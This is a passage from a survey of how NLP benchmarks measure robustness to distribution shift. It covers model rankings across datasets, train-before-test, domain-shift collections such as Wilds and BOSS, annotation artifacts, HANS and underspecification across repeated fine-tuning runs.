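The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, a task of detecting tumors in tissue images. The shifted test images come from a hospital not in the training data and differ mainly in how laboratories stained and scanned the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%, so the original score was almost useless for choosing between them.

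The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher scores on the original source do worse after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining a shortcut with wrong training labels. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, coloring the digits so that color partly predicted the label and flipping some of the labels at random. They trained each network until it made no errors on the training set. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Networks that did better on the original source also did better on the shifted test when few training labels were flipped, but did worse when many were. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with geographic region as the shortcut.

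They argue that a network can fit a wrong label only by memorizing irrelevant details of the mislabeled item. Each detail has little effect on new items from the same source, but a shift that changes many of them at once produces errors. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the original source and lowered it on the shifted one, because they contained more wrong labels to memorize. Models trained on satellite images still showed a positive relation between the two accuracies when training stopped before they had memorized the labels.

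The satellite experiment used extreme label noise, with a corruption rate of one half, and both experiments used images. These results show that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common in language tasks.

For question answering, the best evidence comes from Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. The 15 include the four new sets of Miller and colleagues, as well as trivia, school science and medical questions. Most models did worse on the other datasets, and those fine-tuned in the usual way on all of SQuAD's training data followed the same trend regardless of architecture.

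The researchers then measured each model's "effective robustness", meaning how far it lies above that trend. If the trend predicts an average of 60 on the other datasets for a given SQuAD score, a model that reaches 66 has an effective robustness of 6. Model size had no strong effect on this measure in the two model families where they isolated size. Two training methods designed to make models robust did not noticeably improve effective robustness, and neither did methods that update only a small part of the model.

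Effective robustness did depend on how much the model had learned from SQuAD. Models that answered with no SQuAD examples, or with just a few in the prompt, were well above the trend. When the team increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, the models' effective robustness fell. The best fully fine-tuned model beat the best model with examples in its prompt by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two were about equal on the other datasets.

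The trend therefore supports comparisons only between models that learned the task in the same way. If two models learned it differently, one may lead by 10 points on SQuAD and have no lead on other test sets. General language models do differ in this way, since each developer chooses its own training data.

### Hardt's case for fixed test sets

Whether these results count against fixed test sets depends on what the sets are used for. XLNet matched humans on SQuAD but was 10 points behind them on Amazon reviews, so its SQuAD score would badly mislead someone who needs to know how well it handles product reviews. But someone who only wants to choose the better of two models would usually choose correctly using SQuAD scores. BERT-Large, for example, beats both BiDAF models on SQuAD, on the new Wikipedia set and on Amazon. The order is less reliable among models with similar scores, and XLNet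 fell from first place on SQuAD to fifth on Amazon.

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses this difference to defend benchmarks. He accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that researchers overfit to test sets and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. He argues that scores do not replicate even between similar datasets but rankings do, which makes rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". On this view, a benchmark succeeds if researchers can use it to identify which methods are better.

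His main example is ImageNet, the image benchmark behind much of the progress in deep learning during the 2010s. On the re-collected test set, accuracies were 11% to 14% lower, but the order of the models hardly changed. But that set still had the same classes as the old one. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) instead presents a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible.

Like ImageNet, ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 training images each, but the two share no classes. ImageNet has 147 categories of dogs, while ImageNot's classes are deliberately unrelated and include "cleats" and "batter". Its images come from a huge web crawl. A program chose them by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A classifier could tell which of the two datasets an image came from with 97% accuracy. By the usual substitute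 for Ben-David's distance, the datasets are therefore almost as far apart as possible.

Salaudeen and Hardt took nine well-known designs, from AlexNet in 2012 to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They fixed the budget for adjusting training settings in advance so that they could not keep adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. Accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, at about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the designs ranked in the same order. Their improvements relative to AlexNet's accuracy also matched across the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

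The result suggests that researchers would have preferred the same designs if ImageNot had been the benchmark all along. It does not show that a model trained on ImageNet would work on ImageNot's images, because every design was trained on the new data. The result is therefore more useful to a team choosing an architecture to train than to a customer using a finished model. The nine designs are also separated by large advances made over about a decade. The researchers note that closely matched models can have overlapping error bars. In a variant of the test with blurred, cropped and otherwise altered images, ConvNeXt overtook the usual leader on both datasets.

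### Why rankings conflict for general models

Hardt thinks that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to general language models. Competitors on ImageNet trained on the same images, but language model developers choose their own data, and some include much more material that resembles the benchmark tasks. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crams for an exam and beats a stronger one who doesn't. A developer might, for example, add thousands of multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test. This differs from contamination because the training data need not include any test items.

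In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2024) compared 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 did substantially better than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. The difference vanished once all the models had been fine-tuned on the same task data. Much of the apparent progress on these two benchmarks therefore came from better preparation for the test.

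Hardt's other concern is that general models compete on many tasks, and a leaderboard must combine the results. Suppose a leaderboard compares two models by their average rank over three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, behind model B. A leads with an average rank of 1.33, against 1.67 for B. Now two weaker models enter. They finish below A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

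No method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind, as social choice theory has shown for elections. Averaging accuracies would avoid this one, but tasks with widely spread scores would then count for more than tasks where scores are close together. The more the rankings differ between tasks, the more the overall order depends on how the leaderboard combines them.

### Equal preparation before the test

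Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before scoring it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tests this with 61 open models of at most 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The study fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 versions, and compared the resulting rankings.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on roughly 76% of pairs. With fine-tuning, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Before fine-tuning, even benchmarks for the same skill disagreed. The τ between the two mathematics tests was 0.55,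 and it rose to 0.84 with fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning itself might make the rankings agree. To check this, the researchers measured how well each model, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this text was close to the benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The rankings after fine-tuning therefore seem to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

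The choice of benchmarks may have contributed to the result. The researchers excluded six for irregularities during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models, and most of the rest are multiple-choice tests. The *train-before-test* method has since become the basis of LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data.

Equal preparation may also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a leaderboard as a game in which developers spend money on benchmark-specific training to rank higher. If two models are nearly equal in quality, the developer of the weaker one can take the lead by spending a little. The other developer then spends slightly more, and this continues until first place is no longer worth the cost and one of them gives up. The winner then has no reason to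 keep spending so much, but once it cuts back, the loser can cheaply overtake it again. The game therefore has no stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, and the ranking at any moment may reflect spending instead of quality.

If the organizers fine-tune every model first, developers lose the easy gains, and overtaking a better model takes far more effort. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this leaves exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer does extra preparation and models rank by quality. In their case study, after the organizers fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps, a developer would need at least 384,668 more steps to change the order. The study compared five models from the Qwen2.5 family, each at least twice the size of the next. Rivals at the top of a leaderboard may be much closer. The proof also assumes that a single number captures a model's quality on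 the benchmark.

A more practical difficulty is choosing the preparation data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Many benchmarks have no training data, and MMLU's training data is largely reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

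Wang and Heckel therefore train models on the test questions without using their answers. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then answers each test question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer. On MATH500, the choice of that single question changed the result by less than 1%. Models also did about equally well on test questions left out of this training, so they had not merely fitted the questions they trained on.

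The method made the rankings on two mathematics tests agree much better, as supervised fine-tuning had done in the Hardt group's experiments. It also removed most of the advantage of models that other researchers had trained for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, variants of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math outperformed the base model by 27% on average, but the gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through the same preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead.

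Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But before comparing the models, they train both with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced some of the variants. The base model may have caught up because it learned the same skill, rather than because it already had it. The experiment cannot easily separate these explanations.

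The ranking after fine-tuning is the wrong one for people who use a model without fine-tuning it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that ranking for choosing a model to adapt, and direct scores for judging whether a model is ready to use. They also acknowledge that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, so the method can't be used on many widely used models.

Equal preparation also leaves distribution shift largely untested, because Zhang and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model only on the benchmark they had prepared it for. Awadalla and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model less robust on other sources. Two models that score the same after equal preparation could still differ widely on other kinds of user input. Testing each fine-tuned model on data from several domains would show whether they do.

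## Collections of datasets from different domains

A domain-shift benchmark groups several datasets for the same task, each from a different kind of text. Researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on the others without giving it examples from the new domains. They report either the gap between its scores on the old and new domains or its score on the group of inputs where it does worst. Miller and colleagues wrote new questions for every source. Reusing existing datasets takes much less work, so a collection can cover more tasks and domains. But the datasets often differ in more than their domain, which makes the gaps harder to interpret.

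### Splitting and pairing datasets

Researchers can split one dataset by its metadata, such as author or genre, or pair two similar datasets from different sources. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) did both with seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by type of food, Amazon reviews by product, and the inference dataset MNLI by genre. They also paired SST-2, a set of short reviews by film critics, with IMDb, which has long reviews by ordinary viewers.

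The comparison covered 13 models, ranging from simple word counts to pretrained transformers such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of general text before fine-tuning. The pretrained models' scores usually fell much less on new domains. On a sentence similarity test, the score of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell by over 35% from one set of captions to another, while the score of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, rose slightly. Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller gaps. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, but the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens and GloVe, the word vectors used in some of the weaker models, on about 840 billion.

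Hendrycks and colleagues also checked whether a film-review classifier was less confident on unrelated text, such as newsgroup posts. If so, a system could abstain when its confidence is low. Older models were often more confident on the unrelated text than on film reviews. Pretrained models were better than chance at telling the two kinds of text apart, but their confidence on them still overlapped.

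### Wilds and the worst-served groups

*Wilds* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets, mostly of images. Two contain ordinary text and one contains program code. Its makers worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that occur in real use, and kept only those that substantially lowered the performance of standard models. They also required training data from several domains, so that a training method could learn what stays the same across them.

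| Dataset | Task | What varies | Comparison score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2% (average) | 56.0% (worst group) |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | 71.9% (average) | 53.8% (10th percentile of reviewers) |
| Py150 | Predict the next piece of code | Code repository | 75.4% (known repositories) | 67.9% (new repositories) |

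CivilComments has 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments. Its 16 overlapping groups each combine one of eight identities, such as "female" or "Muslim", with one of two labels, toxic or non-toxic. Separating the labels matters because a classifier could be equally accurate on comments about two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

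The Amazon test covers 1,334 reviewers who don't appear in the training data, with 75 reviews each. Accuracy ranged from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for another. Some of this spread is chance, since 75 reviews is a small sample. But if the model had the same true accuracy for everyone, the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers would be 65.4%. The measured 10th percentile was 53.8%, which reflects real differences between reviewers.

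*Wilds* also tested three training methods designed to handle distribution shift, but they rarely helped. The main exception was on CivilComments, where Group DRO, which focuses on the group with the highest training loss, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training alone raised it to 69.2%, so most of the improvement seems to come from correcting the shortage of toxic examples, and little from information about demographic groups.

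### GLUE-X and BOSS

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data for eight GLUE tasks and adds 15 test datasets from other sources. The added datasets are mostly popular ones, and all have the same types of label as the originals. On average, fine-tuned models scored about 20% lower on the new sets. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

The average human score fell from 87.1 on the original datasets to 80.1 on the new ones. To make the comparison fair, the annotators received instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labeled 1,000 items from each new one. Almost half of their 5.5-point lead over ELECTRA-large on the new datasets comes from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. They scored 59.0 on that task, and the model scored 37.9. The model scored higher on sentiment, 94.7 to 92.4. The human figures for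 three of the eight tasks were still provisional.

BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment, toxicity, natural language inference, question answering, and named entity recognition, which means finding names of people, places and the like. Each task has one training dataset and three shifted test sets, for a total of 20. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built it because they thought earlier collections, including GLUE-X, relied too much on popularity. They chose datasets by three rules:

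1. The training dataset must be large and varied.
2. The test datasets must come from different text sources, with at most one per source, and have relatively low similarity in meaning.
3. Among the candidates from one source, the dataset on which the trained model does worst has priority.

To measure similarity, they used SimCSE, a model that turns each text into a vector. They averaged the vectors in each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, on a scale where identical datasets score 100. For sentiment, they chose Amazon reviews for training because these cover 29 product categories. They then trained the language model T5-large on them and tested it on all the candidates. Results for six of the seven were:

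| Dataset | Text | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9% | Training |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% | None |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% | None |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% | Test |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% | Test |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to fool a model | 57.3 | 47.4% | Test |

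Similarity doesn't predict accuracy well here. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than IMDb is, yet the model is about half as accurate on DynaSent as on IMDb. The averaged vectors mainly reflect what the texts are about, while accuracy also depends on how annotators labeled them. For example, IMDb has only positive and negative reviews, while SST, SemEval and DynaSent also have a neutral class, which makes the task harder.

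Yuan and colleagues found that five training methods meant to improve robustness had no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested larger models without fine-tuning. With Amazon examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 87.8% on Amazon, below the fine-tuned T5-large, but 77.2% on DynaSent, about 30 points above T5-large. In named entity recognition, however, the fine-tuned model did better on the shifted sets too.

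Miller and colleagues found a linear relation between old and new scores on their re-collected test sets, but Yuan and colleagues, who varied model size, training length and the amount of data, also found other patterns. In sentiment analysis, models that improved on the training domain improved steadily on the others. In inference, accuracy on some shifted sets first fell as models improved on MNLI, and then rose. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, and only later learn the task itself. In toxicity detection, models that did better on the original comments did worse on toxic comments altered by an automatic attack.

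### Why a drop may not measure shift

A lower score on a second dataset can come from the new domain, from harder items, or from different labeling rules. *Wilds* therefore recommends keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. If a model trained on the new domain does much better there than a model trained elsewhere, the difference is due to the shift.

Their experiments with Amazon product categories show that the usual comparison can be misleading. A model trained on reviews of books, films, home goods and electronics scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% on clothing reviews, so the shift appeared to have almost no effect. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing. The first comparison hid a loss of nearly 8 points because clothing reviews are easier to classify.

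A performance gap between groups can also be mistaken for an effect of distribution shift. In records of police stops in New York, a model that predicted whether a person carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training separate models on those groups and locations did not narrow the gaps, so a shift between them was not the cause. *Wilds* suggests that biased policing may have made the data noisier for some groups, and it leaves the dataset out.

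The fixed-test comparison requires a lot of labeled training data from each new domain, and this is often unavailable. In CivilComments, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training set, too few to train a good model on their own. The benchmark's makers therefore compared performance on the worst group with the average, and they acknowledge that some of the 36-point gap may arise because annotators disagree more about certain groups. Similarly, performance may be lower for some Amazon reviewers because their text gives little indication of their star rating.

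Testing a model without fine-tuning it gives a rough check on whether one dataset is harder than another. T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, scored 41 points lower on SemEval than on Amazon. GPT-3.5-turbo, which was prompted without examples and not fine-tuned for the experiment, scored 17 points lower. This suggests that a substantial part of T5-large's loss comes from SemEval being harder or having different labels. The estimate is loose because GPT-3.5-turbo may have seen more product reviews than tweets in pretraining.

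Differences in conventions between datasets can also lower scores. On NewsQA, all three large language models that Yuan and colleagues tested scored 1 to 6 points higher with prompt examples from NewsQA than with examples from SQuAD. The researchers suggest that the NewsQA examples conveyed the expected style of question. AdversarialQA, another of BOSS's question-answering sets, uses the same Wikipedia passages as SQuAD, so the domain stays the same, but its questions were written to fool a model. The fine-tuned model scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA.

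A pair of datasets can also be too similar to test much. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI's telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on them, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. These scores could mean that BERT is robust or that the shift is mild. Testing a weaker model as well helps to tell which. The two sets of captions in the sentence-similarity test evidently differed in ways that matter, because the LSTM's score fell sharply between them. IMDb and SST, a common pair in earlier robustness tests, have a SimCSE similarity of 84.6, one of the highest among the sentiment datasets that Yuan and colleagues compared.

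Choosing datasets for their large drops solves this problem, but the average drop in such a collection no longer estimates the effect of a typical change of domain, because the collection leaves out harmless changes. For example, *Wilds* tested a shift to new reviewers on Yelp, where accuracy at the 10th percentile was 56.0%, against 60.1% expected by chance, and did not include it in the benchmark. BOSS's third rule may favor datasets with noisy or unusual labels, since these lower a model's score as effectively as a new domain does. The rule is still reasonable for comparing training methods, because it keeps out saturated tests.

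### Whether one shifted test predicts another

Researchers often test generalization on a single shifted dataset and assume that a model that does well on it will also cope with other shifts. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption for natural language inference. They used two open model families, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested it on the other dataset and six more. They removed neutral items because datasets differ in how they define neutral. This leaves two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

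With 128 training examples from SNLI, the largest models had these average accuracies over three runs:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears to generalize well if it is tested only on MNLI, but it does no better than chance on PAWS, a set of reworded sentences designed to mislead models. The choice of test set also determines which model looks more robust. OPT beats OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail, which comes from science exams, but trails it by 22 on WNLI, which tests whether models can tell what a pronoun refers to.

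Scores on two shifted sets may rise together during fine-tuning simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated partial correlations:

1. Save the model at several points, or checkpoints, during fine-tuning, and score each checkpoint on the training source and on every shifted set.
2. For each shifted set d, fit a curve f that predicts the score on d from the score on the training source.
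3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score at each checkpoint t. The remainder, or residual, is e_t = s_t(d) − f(s_t(source)).
4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals of two shifted sets.

Suppose a checkpoint scores 95% on SNLI, and the curves predict that it will score 70% on RTE and 60% on HANS. If it actually scores 74% and 63%, its residuals are +4 and +3 points. The partial correlation is positive if checkpoints that score above the prediction on RTE usually also do so on HANS.

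The correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size and did not clearly depend on whether the training data came from SNLI or MNLI. Replacing the flexible curves with straight lines made little difference.

This finding is compatible with the linear trends across models that Miller and colleagues reported. Those trends describe how scores on different datasets rise together, and partial correlation removes that shared rise. The study shows that the remaining variation, which would distinguish an unusually robust model from a merely accurate one, may not carry over from one test to another.

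The evidence covers only one task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters. The training sets were tiny, and some models barely learned the task. OLMo2 13B, fine-tuned on 128 MNLI examples, reached only 61.2% on MNLI. When a model scores close to chance, as OPT did on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, its residuals are probably mostly noise and unlikely to correlate with anything. Larger training sets might produce steadier results. Even so, the differences in the table are large enough to support reporting several shifted sets separately instead of relying on one.

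### Models that may have seen every domain

Yang et al. and Yuan et al. both warned that it was unclear which datasets count as out-of-distribution for large language models. Yuan et al. concluded that researchers could confirm only a shift over time for these models, using data released after a model's pretraining ended.

Later work has often kept using these benchmarks without resolving the problem. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it compares. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), presents BOSS as a test of how language models handle unfamiliar data, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites *Wilds*, GLUE-X and BOSS as major benchmarks. Boglioni and colleagues tried to find out whether their models had seen the test sets in pretraining,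 but most of their checks were inconclusive. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching such a large corpus proved harder than they expected.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. ImageNet-C, an older test made of artificially corrupted photographs, is often no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web-scale data, according to the LAION-C research summarized in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025). LAION-C therefore uses a newly generated set of harder corruptions. A collection of natural text is harder to update this way because web corpora already contain reviews, tweets and news articles.

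Broad pretraining undermines some tests more than others, depending on the kind of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* distinguishes diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, where a shortcut that worked in training stops working. Pretraining on every domain can remove diversity shift, but a model may still rely on a shortcut in familiar text. In CivilComments, every demographic group appears in the training data, yet worst-group accuracy was still only 56%. Worst-group scores therefore remain meaningful for a model trained on text from all the domains, provided it hasn't memorized the test items.

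The gap between domains is harder to interpret for a general model, because neither domain is clearly "in-distribution". GPT-3.5-turbo, given no examples, scored 86% on product reviews and 68% on tweets. Those scores are useful to a company that wants to analyze tweets, whatever caused the difference.

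## Tests built to expose shortcuts and missing skills

Collections of datasets can show that a model does worse on some kinds of text, but they seldom show why. A stress test starts from a suspected cause, such as matching words instead of interpreting whole sentences, and uses items that a model relying on that shortcut must get wrong. This approach grew out of evidence that models could score well on inference datasets when given only half of each item.

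### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, the label describes how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with a classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighboring words from the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always picking the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%.

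The clues came from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a caption, many added a negation or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Many captions were about dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal". To write a neutral one, they often added a purpose or a cause. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these last two habits, because their example included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

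A random split puts the same habits into the training and test sets, so a model that learns them gets a higher held-out score. Gururangan and colleagues examined how much full models benefited by dividing the test items into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The model must have used the premises, because the clues alone give the wrong answer on every hard item. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, since items that a simple classifier misses may also have unusual wording or wrong labels.

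The problem extends beyond SNLI and MNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites research in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Deleting the easy items can create new shortcuts. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that an item is entailed or neutral. The shortcut comes from how often the word appears with each label, even though each item is correct on its own.

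### HANS

Gururangan and colleagues also found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A model could learn that any hypothesis made of the premise's words is entailed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the test set HANS to detect models that use this rule or either of two narrower versions of it.

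| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

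The rules work well on ordinary data. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those 133 with a second shortcut about negation and still keep the overlap rule.

A program generated HANS from templates. Each rule has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 items, for 30,000 in total. The team chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so a model could not fail merely because a verb was unfamiliar.

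Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right where the shortcut rules work. Where the rules fail, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that simply swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The split between near-perfect and near-zero scores is much better evidence of a shortcut than a low average, because random guessing would also produce a low average.

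HANS can detect only faults that somebody suspected, so a model could pass it and still rely on some other shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) tries to depend less on human suspicion by searching for shortcuts automatically, and then trains the model to rely on them less. An ordinary BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the lexical-overlap items where the rule fails. Training against the shortcuts that the search found raised the score on those items to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. With a simpler search for single words associated with a label, the score on the same items was 40.1%. The advantage of the fuller search is uncertain, because its result averages three training runs with a spread of 18.9 points, and the simpler search had only one run.

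### One hundred copies of BERT

Scores on HANS often differ greatly between runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT and the random order of the training examples.

All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the lexical-overlap items where the rule fails, and from 0% to 66% on swaps of subject and object. All the copies answered the same questions, so the spread comes from differences between the models.

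*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that compared these copies' positions in the loss landscape, the surface that gives the training error for every setting of the weights. The copies that handled the lexical-overlap items fairly well lay in one basin, and those that followed the rule lay in another. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have produced two distinct kinds of solution that fit the training data about equally well.

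In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast underspecification with cases where the training data favor a shortcut. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in a set of medical photographs. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so the model with the best held-out score had to use them, and every well-trained copy would fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With underspecification, a model without the fault may score just as well on the held-out test, but developers can't use that test to identify it.

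D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Across the 100 models, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so choosing the best model on MNLI would hardly have helped on HANS. The correlation between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on items with spelling errors was higher, at about 0.4. HANS accuracy also had little relation to accuracy on the other stress tests, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.2. In a separate sentence-similarity task, models trained in the same way differed greatly in how closely their ratings followed gender stereotypes about occupations.

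This does not contradict the straight-line trends that Miller and colleagues found, because their models differed widely in accuracy, while these were within about a point of each other on MNLI. Such small differences can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09% better than average on the test set. For the larger version, the differences between runs were more consistent across the validation and test sets.

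D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to an architecture or a training method. A developer who retrains a model should therefore repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score hasn't changed.

### Training on examples of the fault

Developers can also train a model on items like those in a stress test. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, the failures became less severe. Such an improvement could mean that the model has learned to use grammar or has only learned the templates.

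*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that existing paraphrase datasets had few pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings, so models trained on them could not tell apart "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The PAWS dataset has 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, some of which are paraphrases. A program made some pairs by swapping words and others by translating sentences into another language and back. People then judged the pairs, but *ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces another paraphrase dataset, notes that a considerable portion of PAWS is noisy.

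Leading models scored below 40% on PAWS, but 85% after PAWS examples were added to their training data. The 85% is an in-distribution score, because the same procedure produced both the training and test pairs. There is some evidence that the models learned more than the quirks of that procedure. Models that could not use a word's wider context still failed after the same training, so the pairs apparently had no easy word-level clues.

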